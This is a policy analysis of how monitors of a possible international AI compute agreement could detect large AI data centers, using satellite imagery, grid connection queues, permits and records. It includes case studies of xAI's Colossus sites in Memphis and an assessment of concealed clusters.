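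The evidence on power now favours the reply. An estimate that is off by a quarter, or even by half, can still distinguish a 20 MW site from a 200 MW one. The objection still holds for the type of chip, which Epoch AI infers from the site's owner and opening date. It uses estimates of which chips each company has bought and assumes that they go into service about three months after sale. This method is reasonable for Google or Microsoft but would work poorly for a state that hides its purchases.

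A cautious monitor would have to assume the owner has the best chips it could plausibly have obtained. Under a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, every undeclared site with about 80 MW of IT power would then be suspect. Some would turn out to be ordinary data centers, and the monitor would need an inspection or other intelligence to find out which.

### Why finding a site is harder

Epoch AI usually learns that a site exists from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and databases, then uses satellite images to locate and measure it. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which researchers took locations from commercial records and checked each one against satellite and aerial images. They warn that some data centers may be too new to appear in the images.

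*Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT* also concluded after an exercise at Abilene that satellite images are most useful for confirming clues from other sources. The exercise was easy because OpenAI's chief executive had already named the town. Baker and colleagues likewise expect images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A secret project would leave fewer clues to confirm, with no press release and probably no public permit.

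Without such clues, analysts have to identify a data center by its appearance, but contractors install much of the distinctive cooling and power equipment after the shell is complete. At Abilene, Building 1 started running about nine months after its shell was finished, and Building 3 about eight months after images showed some of its chillers. An analyst who waited for the cooling equipment would have had at most eight or nine months of warning, out of a window of about 16 months.

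Experienced analysts can sometimes recognise a company's data centers by their design, because companies tend to reuse designs. Epoch AI recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi this way. A large substation next to an unfinished building is another clue, although the Federation of American Scientists cautions that it may serve a neighbour. Substations may also be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and Epoch AI notes that they often are in China. The federation doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. It describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual.

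### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map?

Epoch AI's database roughly shows how much a small group can find with public records and commercial satellite images. In November 2025, it covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media. A year later, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent.

Better searching explains only part of this increase. The database grew from just over a dozen sites to 96, but the sites it already contained, such as Abilene, were also filling up.

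Given the uncertainty in that estimate, the database still misses between 21 and 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If the missing chips do as much computing per watt as the rest, the database leaves out about 18 GW of IT power (range 4 to 35 GW). Even 4 GW could power about 50 clusters, each equivalent to 100,000 H100s, if they used chips like those at Abilene.

Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites and on the United States, and with some exceptions leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also thinks that many data centers smaller than 100 MW could add up to a significant share of capacity. An agreement that required owners to declare their data centers would quickly identify many of the missing sites, and intelligence agencies have far better tools than Epoch AI. But until someone identifies the rest, a monitor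 can't distinguish a hidden cluster from a commercial data center that nobody has catalogued.

### How small a site can satellites find?

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program in 2025 to recognise data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the program's true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW.

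Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, so it is hard to judge how impressive the perfect score is. They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters as much as the number of misses when searching a whole country. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms for every million buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their size limit rests on a single analysis, and that a more thorough search might find smaller sites.

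Cooling needs are a physical reason to expect a limit of about this size. A 10 MW data center fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket. At 0.1 MW, it fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

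A limit of 10 MW corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, or about 12,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those at Abilene. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site just below 10 MW could hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents in three years and be no easier to see.

A state might also divide its chips among many small sites linked by distributed training, so that no single site would have to look like a frontier data center. Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide 5,000-chip clusters, each using about 6 MW. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 H100s, and each would fall in the range where Clymer's sample had no sites. How well distributed training would work at that scale is uncertain.

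For data centers above 10 MW, identifying which ones are used for AI is a bigger problem than finding them. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, with 70 percent confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers of this size, and said this was probably an undercount. Most had nothing to do with AI. According to a 2024 estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart, more than 80 percent of data center power went to other uses. Even after finding every large data center, a monitor would still have hundreds of sites to sort through.

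### Sites that someone is trying to hide

All these limits assume that the owner does not try to avoid detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners deliberately hide their sites, monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide, but say that concealment has had too little research. Their conclusion is mostly a judgement, since nobody has published a test in which one team hid a large cluster and another tried to find it.

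Teague and colleagues examine in detail whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents in a data center concealed on the seabed, and whether anyone would notice.

Powering and cooling the cluster would be manageable, because undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW it would need and seawater removes heat efficiently. But the cluster would be much larger than anything now on the seabed, with 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Microsoft's largest experimental pod, which spent two years off the Orkney Islands, used 240 kW.

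Repairs would be the main obstacle. Servers in Microsoft's pod failed at about one eighth of the usual rate, probably because it contained dry nitrogen and no people. But a large training run also depends on thousands of optical connections, and technicians often fix these by unplugging or cleaning them. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. A state could install a great deal of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but this would take a lot of money and time.

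Once the pods were running, satellites would probably not see them. Light doesn't penetrate far enough into the water, and radar pulses don't reach submerged objects. In most open coastal waters, the waste heat would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. It could warm the surface of calm water, such as a lake, by about 0.7°C, or by as much as 2.4°C in summer, which a thermal satellite might detect. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, but the microphones would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, and many other machines connected to the power grid make a similar sound.

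Monitors would be much more likely to detect the cluster during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need pressure vessels similar to those of the pods, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pods. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables the cluster would need. Satellites can watch the shipyards and track the ships. Monitors could miss a cable laid before monitoring began, or work that looked like an ordinary commercial project, but later maintenance would probably bring ships back to the site.

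Technicians could reach and repair equipment at the underground and disguised industrial sites that Teague and colleagues consider more likely. At a disguised site, deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Such sites might be easier to detect than underwater ones once running, but their construction would be harder to recognise, so more of the detection window could pass before anyone noticed.

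## How much earlier do power connections and permits reveal a site?

Developers can start filing paperwork for a data center a year or more before crews clear the land. They must request electricity and usually need approval from a local government and an environmental regulator. A monitor who could read all these files would learn of most projects earlier than a satellite analyst, and would know their planned size. But outsiders see only some of the files, often late. The few cases with known dates suggest that public information appears several months before land clearing at best, and sometimes no earlier than the clearing itself.

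### How a site gets power

Texas has one of the best-documented procedures. Its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), treats any site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more as a large load. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) explains the steps. The developer applies to the company that runs the local transmission lines, stating the site's peak demand and when it wants power, and submits a plan showing how demand will rise to that peak in stages. The transmission company informs ERCOT, which gives the project an identification number.

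Engineers at the transmission company then simulate how the grid would perform with the new site connected, both normally and during faults. Their study identifies any new lines or equipment the grid needs. ERCOT has ten working days to comment on the draft study and can extend that period by twenty. It has another ten to review the final version. The developer then has 180 days to sign the agreements, provide financial security and tell the transmission company to go ahead.

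Construction of the connection generally starts only then. The connection often includes a substation, which lowers the transmission line's voltage to a level the site can use. The last step is energising, when the operator lets the site draw power. Before that, ERCOT checks that its control room is receiving accurate readings from the site.

The staged plan would be especially useful to a monitor because it dates each increase in power. A monitor could see, for example, when a campus was expected to pass roughly 97 to 113 MW of facility power, enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those at Abilene. ERCOT also tracks how much power each large site uses, so its staff would know when each site began operating, which satellite analysts usually have to infer.

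### How long do developers wait?

Requests for power connections have grown far faster than the grid. Requests to ERCOT from large sites totaled 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By mid-2026 the total had passed 438 GW, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid had ever met. ERCOT (2026) explains that each new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, forcing engineers to repeat them.

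Texas therefore decided in June 2026 to study projects in batches. Developers had until 10 July 2026 to submit documents for the first batch, Batch Zero. ERCOT planned to tell them in spring 2027 how much power each could have, and to publish the final transmission plan that autumn, at least 14 months after the deadline. Developers who missed the first batch have to wait until summer 2027 to apply for the next. Projects with completed studies may keep the capacity they were promised, so the wait varies widely.

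These dates may slip because Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of proposed data centers in August, and ERCOT has to finish it before approving any of them for connection. The audit covers the 250 to 300 projects in Batch Zero (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT was aiming to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

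Waits can be longer in northern Virginia, part of the PJM grid region, which stretches from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois. In 2024 the local utility, Dominion Energy, warned that data centers above 100 MW might wait up to seven years for a connection.

Waiting for equipment adds further delays. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. By the end of that year, GE Vernova, one of the main makers of large gas turbines, had little unsold production left for the years before 2029. Smaller turbines can arrive much sooner. At Abilene, Crusoe finished 360 MW of gas generation about 13 months after ordering its first turbines.

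An order for a transformer or turbine can therefore come well before work starts at a site, but usually only the buyer and the supplier know about it. The order also may not identify a site, because utilities and developers can order equipment before deciding where to use it. A state that had stockpiled transformers could avoid the wait for delivery, and the monitor would lose that part of the warning.

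### Who can see each record?

The earliest and most informative records tend to be the least public. The table shows what is typical in the United States, although local rules differ.

| Record | When the developer files it | Who can see it | What it can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Often before clearing | Utility and grid operator, sometimes the regulator | Location, peak demand, start date, stages of growth |
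| Equipment order | Up to several years before delivery | Buyer and supplier | Type and size of equipment |
| Rezoning request | Before building, where zoning applies | Usually the public | Location, planned use, rough size |
| Tax agreement | Often before construction | Usually the public, once officials vote | Investor, planned spending |
| Building permit | Before the work it covers | Varies by local government | Number and layout of buildings |
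| Water permit | Before the site uses or discharges the water | Varies | Cooling needs |
| Air permit | Before generators or turbines run, and usually before installation | Often the public | Number, size and fuel of the generators |

ERCOT treats information about individual projects as private and publishes only totals, according to *Here's how to find information about data centers in Texas* (2026), a guide by Texas Tribune reporters that The Gilmer Mirror republished. ERCOT has given journalists some figures by county.

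The governor's audit has widened the gap between what officials know and what the public knows. Developers now have to tell regulators about their ownership, finances, water use and plans for generating electricity, and those who refuse could be denied a connection (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). But developers can choose whether ERCOT publishes this information. By 3 December 2026, developers of only six of the 433 projects in the survey had agreed to publication (Skinner 2026, *Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are being built*). That day, ERCOT decided to name only the county for those six, because developers had raised security concerns about giving exact locations. Texas counties can cover thousands of square kilometres, so a monitor would still have to search for the site.

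Commercial disputes sometimes make details public. *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026) describes filings with the federal energy regulator about the terms on which utilities would supply planned data centers in Wisconsin and Illinois. Such disputes are unlikely to expose a secret project, because they depend on a developer being willing to argue in public.

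An arms-control agreement could give inspectors direct access to grid operators' files. In any country that complied, this would be much better than relying on public records, because the operator has each site's location, size and schedule. Companies would probably object for the same commercial and security reasons they have given in Texas.

### What do permits disclose?

A rezoning request is usually the first public sign of where a project is and what kind of building it involves. Building permits add the layout. According to Epoch AI, permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Satellites can't show that number until crews have cleared land for the buildings.

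Water permits can help analysts estimate computing power. Judging by its permit, the building at Google's Omaha site has 212 MW of cooling, so its IT power would be between about 177 and 212 MW if none of that cooling is spare.

Air permits are useful because almost every data center has diesel generators for power cuts, and diesel exhaust is regulated. The permit lists how many generators the owner plans to install and how large they are. Owners often buy enough to run the whole site, which gives a simple estimate:

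**facility power ≈ number of generators × power of each generator**

For example, sixty 3 MW generators would suggest about 180 MW of facility power. Dividing by Epoch AI's overhead factors of 1.2 and 1.4 gives 129 to 150 MW of IT power, enough for roughly 160,000 to 185,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those at Abilene. This method also works for Amazon's standard buildings, whose cooling equipment is hard to see from above.

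The formula can badly overestimate capacity when a site has spare generators, and badly underestimate it when the generators cover only part of the site's peak demand. Epoch AI warns that some owners install far less backup power than peak demand, and that this is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so an owner might reasonably decide not to back up every chip.

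Gas turbines also need an air permit, and their capacity can be misleading in the same way. Abilene's gas plant has a capacity of 360 MW, less than a third of the campus's facility power of nearly 1,180 MW. A monitor should therefore treat generating capacity as a rough minimum for a site's power and look for other evidence, such as the substation or the cooling equipment.

Permits describe plans, which can change. They are also hard to collect systematically because only some local governments publish them online, and practice varies even more between countries. Epoch AI uses AI tools to search local databases but still has to check some documents by hand.

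### How far ahead of land clearing do records appear?

Nobody seems to have measured the usual gap between a first filing and land clearing, so the best evidence is a handful of cases.

Microsoft's Fayetteville campus became public eight months before land clearing began. But at Ajman, the developer announced the project more than five months after the first construction yards became visible.

A case in Bells, north of Dallas, was harder to trace. In 2025 a resident saw survey markers on land near his home and suspected a data center. He found no announcement and nothing on the county's meeting agendas, and several local officials told him they knew nothing about it, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *While data centers boom in Texas, their plans stay shrouded in secrecy* (2026). Texas counties generally can't zone land, so a developer outside a city may not need an approval that would put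 the project on a public agenda.

Grid requests probably reveal a site before satellites can. Henry reports in *Large Load Update* that most of the large projects under study in Texas in late 2025 were aiming to start by the second quarter of 2028. If a developer applied in October 2025 for power in June 2028, and could build as fast as Crusoe did at Abilene, it wouldn't have to clear land until February 2027. ERCOT would then know about the project 16 months before a satellite could see anything. Many developers start building before they have a firm connection, so the actual lead will often be shorter.

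A monitor with only public records should plan on zero to eight months of warning before site clearing. Access to the grid operator's files might extend that to a year or more, but only for sites that apply for a grid connection.

Old infrastructure can also mislead. An analyst who noticed Abilene's first substation in 2022, two years before the land clearing, would have known that someone wanted 200 MW there, but not that the substation would power one of the world's largest AI clusters.

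### Most requests never become data centers

The queue contains far more projects than anyone will build. ERCOT had more than 1,800 projects in its queue in August 2026, about 90 percent of them data centers. Energy experts told the Texas Tribune that many requests come from developers who hope to lease an early-stage project to someone else at a profit. In November 2025, the large sites that had drawn power made up about 2 percent of the total demand in ERCOT's process. This low share shows that a request is weak evidence that a site will be built, though it isn't a completion rate, because many of the other projects had applied too recently to be finished.

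If a monitor treated every request as a warning, it would have more than 1,600 possible data centers to investigate in Texas alone. It could narrow the list by checking whether a developer owns the land, has financial backers, has secured water or has signed a tenant. Even a signed tenant doesn't guarantee that a site will be built, since some tenants have withdrawn. Batch Zero should help, because by about June 2027 developers will have to provide financial security and prove that they control their sites. Such a rule makes the remaining requests more credible, but it shortens the warning because the monitor has to wait for the deadline.

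Developers can also hide who they are. Some buy land through shell companies whose names have no obvious link to a technology company, and some ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Texas law lets officials discuss land deals in private, although they should hold final votes in public. A monitor may learn that somebody is planning a large data center without learning who will use it, which makes the site take longer to assess.

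These practices are nearly useless as a sign of wrongdoing because developers have ordinary commercial reasons for them, such as keeping land prices down or hiding plans from competitors. A violator who used a shell company would look like many legitimate developers.

### Small loads and private power plants

A cluster can be too small for the grid operator's large-load process. With overhead factors of 1.2 to 1.4 and chips like those at Abilene, a site just below ERCOT's 75 MW threshold could run about 66,000 to 77,000 H100-equivalents. That many would be under a limit of 100,000 but well over a limit of 50,000. The utility would still have a record of the customer, but ERCOT would not study the site as a large load.

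Finding AI sites among the utility's smaller customers is difficult because ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines and many factories also run around the clock and can draw a steady 10 MW. Engineers can often tell a site full of electronics from one full of motors, because the two respond differently to disturbances on the grid. But data centers and cryptocurrency mines are harder to tell apart this way. ERCOT classes both as large electronic loads and has seen both disconnect suddenly when the voltage dips. Even if engineers correctly identified a data center, it would usually not be an AI site, because most data centers do other work. Demand is more useful for ruling sites out, since a building that draws 2 MW can't be running 100,000 H100s.

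A data center that generates all its own power on site ("behind the meter") doesn't have to request a grid connection or wait in the queue for one. In the United States, a site powered by gas turbines would normally still need an air permit and a gas supply, often through a new pipeline. The Institute for Progress argued in 2024 that on-site generation was the most practical way to power very large US clusters quickly, because new transmission lines and power plants faced delays of up to ten years. xAI has added this kind of power quickly by installing turbines at its sites.

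Most owners eventually want a grid connection as well, according to Epoch AI. But a connection made after a forbidden cluster starts operating gives no useful warning.

### Have new rules made the warning longer or shorter?

In Texas, ERCOT's process covered only sites that planned to reach the size threshold within two years until December 2025. It now covers large sites however far ahead they apply, so some files will start earlier. But the same reform raised the threshold for sites next to a power plant from 20 MW to 75 MW. Under the same assumptions as before, such a site can now hold about 66,000 H100-equivalents without entering the process, up from about 18,000.

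A separate Texas law from 2025, Senate Bill 6, partly makes up for this. The state utility regulator must now approve any plan for a new large site to share a connection with an existing power plant and offset its consumption against the plant's output. This creates another record, but again only for sites of 75 MW or more.

Batch Zero also offers developers two faster ways to get power. They can build their own generation, which reduces the capacity they need from the grid, or let ERCOT reduce their consumption when demand is high, which allows them to connect before all the new lines are finished. Either way, they still apply to ERCOT, so there is still a record, but less time may pass between the application and first operation.

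State policy on data centers can change within months. Abbott's order in August 2026 stopped projects from advancing towards a grid connection until ERCOT had checked them. By 18 November, Texas environmental regulators had started reviewing data center permits again, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). A pause gives a monitor extra time only if developers stop work on site too.

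Federal rules are moving towards faster connections. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform how they connect large sites. The orders leave each region to write its own rules (Willkie, *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads*, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026) note that FERC's chairman listed "speed to power" among its aims, and that PJM had 60 days to submit its next set of rules. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, acted earlier. FERC accepted its rules for large sites and the power plants that will serve them in January 2026, according to Climate Solutions Law.

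In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new customer with a peak demand of 50 MW or more. If regions adopt that figure, their large-load files will cover smaller clusters than Texas's files do, down to roughly 44,000 to 52,000 H100-equivalents. Quicker studies would shorten the time between a request and first operation, and so reduce warning, but only for projects that are waiting for power rather than for chips or a finished building.

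A July 2025 executive order directed US agencies to speed up approvals for large data centers and their power equipment, and to make federal land available. This shortens the time between filing and construction for projects that need federal approval, but local governments still issue most zoning and building permits.

Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use every year, a threshold low enough to include very small clusters. The reports concern sites that are already running, so they would add little warning of new construction. They could help officials list existing data centers that someone might later fill with AI chips, but the public sees mainly national totals.

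### What if the state controls the records?

Everything so far assumes the authorities keep records honestly. A state building a forbidden cluster could exempt the project from permits, classify the grid study or register the site as an aluminium smelter. It could also tell its utility to give inspectors an edited list. Records from its own agencies would then be weak evidence that no hidden cluster exists.

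Some evidence would probably survive, because a large project involves many organisations that don't all have the same reasons for secrecy. Local officials want credit for investment, contractors have to bid for work, and listed companies have to inform shareholders. The best example is from July 2025, when Bloomberg reporters used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to identify about three dozen planned data centers in the deserts of western China. The developers intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, including models the United States had banned from export to China.

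These documents gave the type and number of chips, which satellites can't detect. They did so even though foreign inspectors had no access to the country and the purchases broke another country's export rules. But the documents recorded plans, and a local approval doesn't prove that a developer obtained the chips. Developers may also exaggerate to win support.

The Chinese data centers were also easier to detect than a treaty violation would be, because they were legal under Chinese law and local governments had little reason to hide them. Once a government knew that foreign analysts were reading its tenders, it could remove the chip models from them or award the contracts in secret. A monitor should save copies of such documents while they are public, and treat a sudden gap as a reason to look more closely.

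Records held abroad are harder for a state to suppress. If the state imports transformers, turbines or cooling equipment, the foreign suppliers will have order dates and specifications, and their governments can demand to see those records. This would work better against a small country than against China, which makes most of this equipment itself.

Official files can still help catch contradictions. If a state registers a site as a warehouse and satellite images show a large substation and rows of chillers, inspectors can ask why a warehouse needs them. In an honest state, the same comparison would quickly clear hundreds of ordinary sites.

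### A connected site may file nothing new

Grid and permit records start when someone wants to build or expand, so they are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. In Texas, an existing site must repeat the large-load process only if its peak demand will rise by 75 MW or more or it changes where it connects to the grid. FERC's suggested definition for PJM likewise begins with a new customer.

A cryptocurrency mine with a 200 MW connection could therefore replace its machines with AI chips without a new large-load request, as long as it stayed within its existing supply. It could also add 74 MW without a request, enough for at least 65,000 more H100-equivalents. New diesel generators might require an air permit, and major electrical work might require a building permit. If the site already runs AI chips and the owner changes only what they are used for, the owner may not have to file anything.

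## How much warning is left when an existing building or powered site is converted?

Moving into an existing building can cut the time needed to start a large cluster from 16 months to between four and eight months. The best-documented case is Colossus, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI installed in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Work began in the spring, the public heard about it in June, and Musk announced in July that the cluster was running. Much of the equipment that makes an AI data center recognisable from above arrived in the last weeks before the cluster opened, or afterwards.

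### From lease to launch

The factory used to make Electrolux appliances. On 27 December 2023, Phoenix Investors (2023), a company that renovates and lets old industrial buildings, announced that it had bought the site. The building covers 785,000 square feet (about 73,000 square metres) and came with a cooling tower and heavy electrical feeds.

xAI rented the building and had a lease by March 2024, according to CoStar's *Home to One of the World's Largest Supercomputers*. Anyone searching property records for xAI would probably have found only a landlord. Phoenix kept the site until May 2026, when it sold the building and 217 acres for $185 million to a subsidiary of SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company (Phoenix Investors (2026)).

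The deal was quick and private. Musk took about a week in March to choose Memphis, according to what Ted Townsend, head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, told Forbes (2024). The chamber is a business group that helped negotiate the deal. xAI had been considering seven or eight other sites. Construction began almost immediately. Officials at the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), signed confidentiality agreements.

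The first public report was misleading about timing. According to Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* (2024), The Information reported on 26 May that xAI's planned supercomputer would be ready by August 2025. A monitor who believed that date would have expected more than a year of warning.

On 5 June, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI would occupy a former manufacturing facility in Memphis (*Velocity Meets Potency*, 2024). Townsend refused to give the address, citing "global security concerns". City council members learned of the project that day or the night before, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). The address was public by 9 July, when MLGW showed the council a satellite image with the substations marked.

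MLGW's managers knew about the project well before the utility's board had voted on it. In a letter of 29 July, *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request* (Memphis Community Against Pollution, 2024), local groups complained that neither the board nor the city council had approved the request for 150 MW. Musk had already declared the cluster live by then.

The table shows the number of days from each event to two possible end dates. One is 22 July, when Musk first said the cluster was running. The other is about 1 September, the weekend when he said all 100,000 of its H100 chips had come online.

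| Date in 2024 | Event | Until 22 July | Until 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | xAI leases the factory and starts work | about 4 months | 5 to 6 months |
| 26 May | The Information reports the plan | 57 days | 98 days |
| 5 June | The chamber announces the project | 47 days | 88 days |
| 9 July | MLGW shows the council where the site is | 13 days | 54 days |
| 24 July | A news site describes gas turbines, apparently from satellite images | 2 days too late | 39 days |

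The public therefore learned of the project seven weeks before the first claimed operation and less than three months before the full cluster. An inspector with access to the utility's files could have known by May, and perhaps as early as March. The location was already public by the time of the satellite images in the last row, so they were not an independent discovery.

### What do the 122 days count?

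Musk wrote in September that Colossus had taken 122 days "from start to finish". NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, also said that the building work and the computer together took 122 days. Neither gave a start date.

If the 122 days ended on the first weekend of September, they began in early May and leave out the early work, since xAI had its lease and, according to Forbes, had started construction at least a month before that. The 122 days may instead have ended with the launch on 22 July, which would put their start on 22 March, consistent with the date of the deal. Either way, a monitor should count from March, because xAI had a site and was working on it from then on. Counted that way, the full cluster took five to six months to build.

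The cluster was also incomplete when it launched in July. Data Center Dynamics (2024) cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that about 32,000 chips were in place, and doubted that training had started, because finding and fixing faults in a new cluster takes time. Epoch AI warns that some companies call a site "operational" when it is drawing power, and others when its computers are online. This ambiguity hardly matters under a limit of 5,000 H100-equivalents, because the partial cluster in July was already about six times the limit. Under a limit of 100,000, it moves the end of the detection window by at least six weeks.

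NVIDIA reports that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Judging by the pace of installation at Abilene, workers couldn't have installed all 100,000 chips in that time, so training presumably began on part of the cluster. A monitor who waited for rack deliveries would have had less than three weeks of warning.

### How did xAI power the cluster before the grid was ready?

In July 2024, Colossus had only 8 MW from the public grid, through the substation that had served Electrolux. That is enough to run roughly 4,000 to 4,600 H100s after allowing for cooling and other overhead. If SemiAnalysis was right about the number of chips, a monitor who relied on the grid supply would have underestimated the cluster's size by a factor of seven or eight.

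xAI made up the difference with portable gas turbines. They began to appear beside the factory in June, according to Michigan Public. By 26 August, opponents of the project had used satellite images and photographs from the property line to count at least 18. In Memphis Community Against Pollution's *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), they identified four turbines of 16 MW each and fourteen smaller ones, reportedly of 2.5 MW. Together these come to 99 MW. Three more seemed to be on site but not yet running.

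Meanwhile, MLGW was raising the old substation's capacity to 50 MW. The job needed several new circuit breakers, according to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*. The utility's chief executive told the council it would cost $760,000 and be finished by 1 August (WREG). A sixfold increase in grid power therefore needed very little new equipment, and a satellite analyst could easily have missed the work.

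On these figures, the site had too little power to run all 100,000 H100s in Musk's September announcement at full load. It had 107 to 149 MW, with 99 MW from turbines and 8 to 50 MW from the grid, while a cluster of that size needs about 175 to 200 MW. The available power would have supported roughly 53,000 to 86,000 chips at full load, though xAI may have installed all 100,000. The estimate is rough because nobody outside the company had verified the size of the smaller turbines.

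The permanent supply came much later. Requests above 100 MW need approval from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies MLGW, and in September 2024 TVA was still reviewing this request. The new substation was in service by 1 May 2025, eight months after the full launch (Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025)). It supplied 142 MW, and the old substation supplied the remaining 8 MW (MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025)). A second new substation, for another 150 MW, was under construction.

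The request for 150 MW went through engineering studies, a public presentation and a board vote. These procedures produce the records a monitor would want, but xAI didn't have to wait for the process to finish before switching on its chips.

### Did the turbines break a permit?

On 31 March 2025, a photographer on a flight arranged for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the local groups, photographed 35 turbines at the site. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, so the other 20 were a clear violation.

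The county health department's statements contradict this account. On 1 August 2024, a county lawyer replied to a 19 July records request that there were no construction or operating applications for the address. The department confirmed in the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) that the turbines had no air permit. A spokeswoman later explained that the department regulated such machines only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. The department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines on 2 July 2025, according to the Tri-State Defender.

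In April 2025, xAI almost certainly had no permit for any of the 35 turbines. The number 15 seems to come from the later permit. The dispute was about whether temporary turbines needed a permit.

The local groups argued that they did. Federal standards apply to turbines that burn fuel at more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) per hour, and each of the 16 MW machines burns about 155 million. The health department disagreed and repeated its view when answering public comments on the permit application, according to E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*. The US Environmental Protection Agency later agreed with the groups' reading. In a passage quoted by the civil rights organisation NAACP, the agency wrote that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources of pollution, to which the exemption doesn't apply.

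A news site described the turbines within eight weeks of the first ones arriving, and the groups had complained to the regulator within three months. But more than a year after the first turbines appeared, the county and its critics still disagreed about whether xAI had broken a rule. In the warning formula, this case has a short observation delay and a very long assessment time.

The increase from at least 18 turbines to 35 took longer to discover. It could have happened at any time in the seven months between the two counts, while xAI was doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips inside the same building. The Federation of American Scientists points out that satellite images would also have shown the extra turbines. A monitor buying one image a month would have cut the possible delay from seven months to a few weeks.

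An agreement on AI could avoid part of this problem by counting all generating equipment on a site, temporary or not. Otherwise a state could power a cluster with trailer-mounted generators for a year while lawyers dispute whether the generators count as temporary.

### Colossus 2

xAI repeated the approach on a larger scale. In March 2025, a company affiliated with it bought a property of about a million square feet on Tulane Road in Memphis for almost $80 million, and the chamber announced the purchase the same day (WREG). By Epoch AI's dates, the first cluster was running in under eight months, so by early November 2025 if work began with the purchase. The site had passed 1 GW by mid-June 2026, about 15 months after xAI bought it.

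The public had almost eight months' notice of Colossus 2, compared with seven weeks for the first Colossus. The notice was longer because xAI announced the purchase, not because the site was easier to see. The buyer's name, CTC Properties, would not have meant much to someone reading the property register.

Memphis utility files would not have given earlier warning either. MLGW wrote in 2025 that xAI had submitted no final request for electricity at Tulane Road, and that the building had only a small domestic gas line. The power came from across the state border. In an April 2026 complaint, the NAACP (2026) alleges that xAI and a subsidiary called MZX Tech installed 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, between August and December 2025 without an air permit. If the first cluster started by early November, the turbines gave at most about three months' notice. They were also under a different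 regulator and another company name.

So a monitor who watched only the building and its local utility could have missed the power supply. Monitors also need to check nearby land, particularly old industrial sites. xAI also bought a former power plant site in Mississippi and declined to disclose its plans for it, according to Bisnow's *Elon Musk's xAI Acquires Power Plant Site Near AI Data Centers*. In December 2025, the company bought a third building, next to Colossus 2, which Musk said would bring its computing capacity in the area to almost 2 GW (Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025)).

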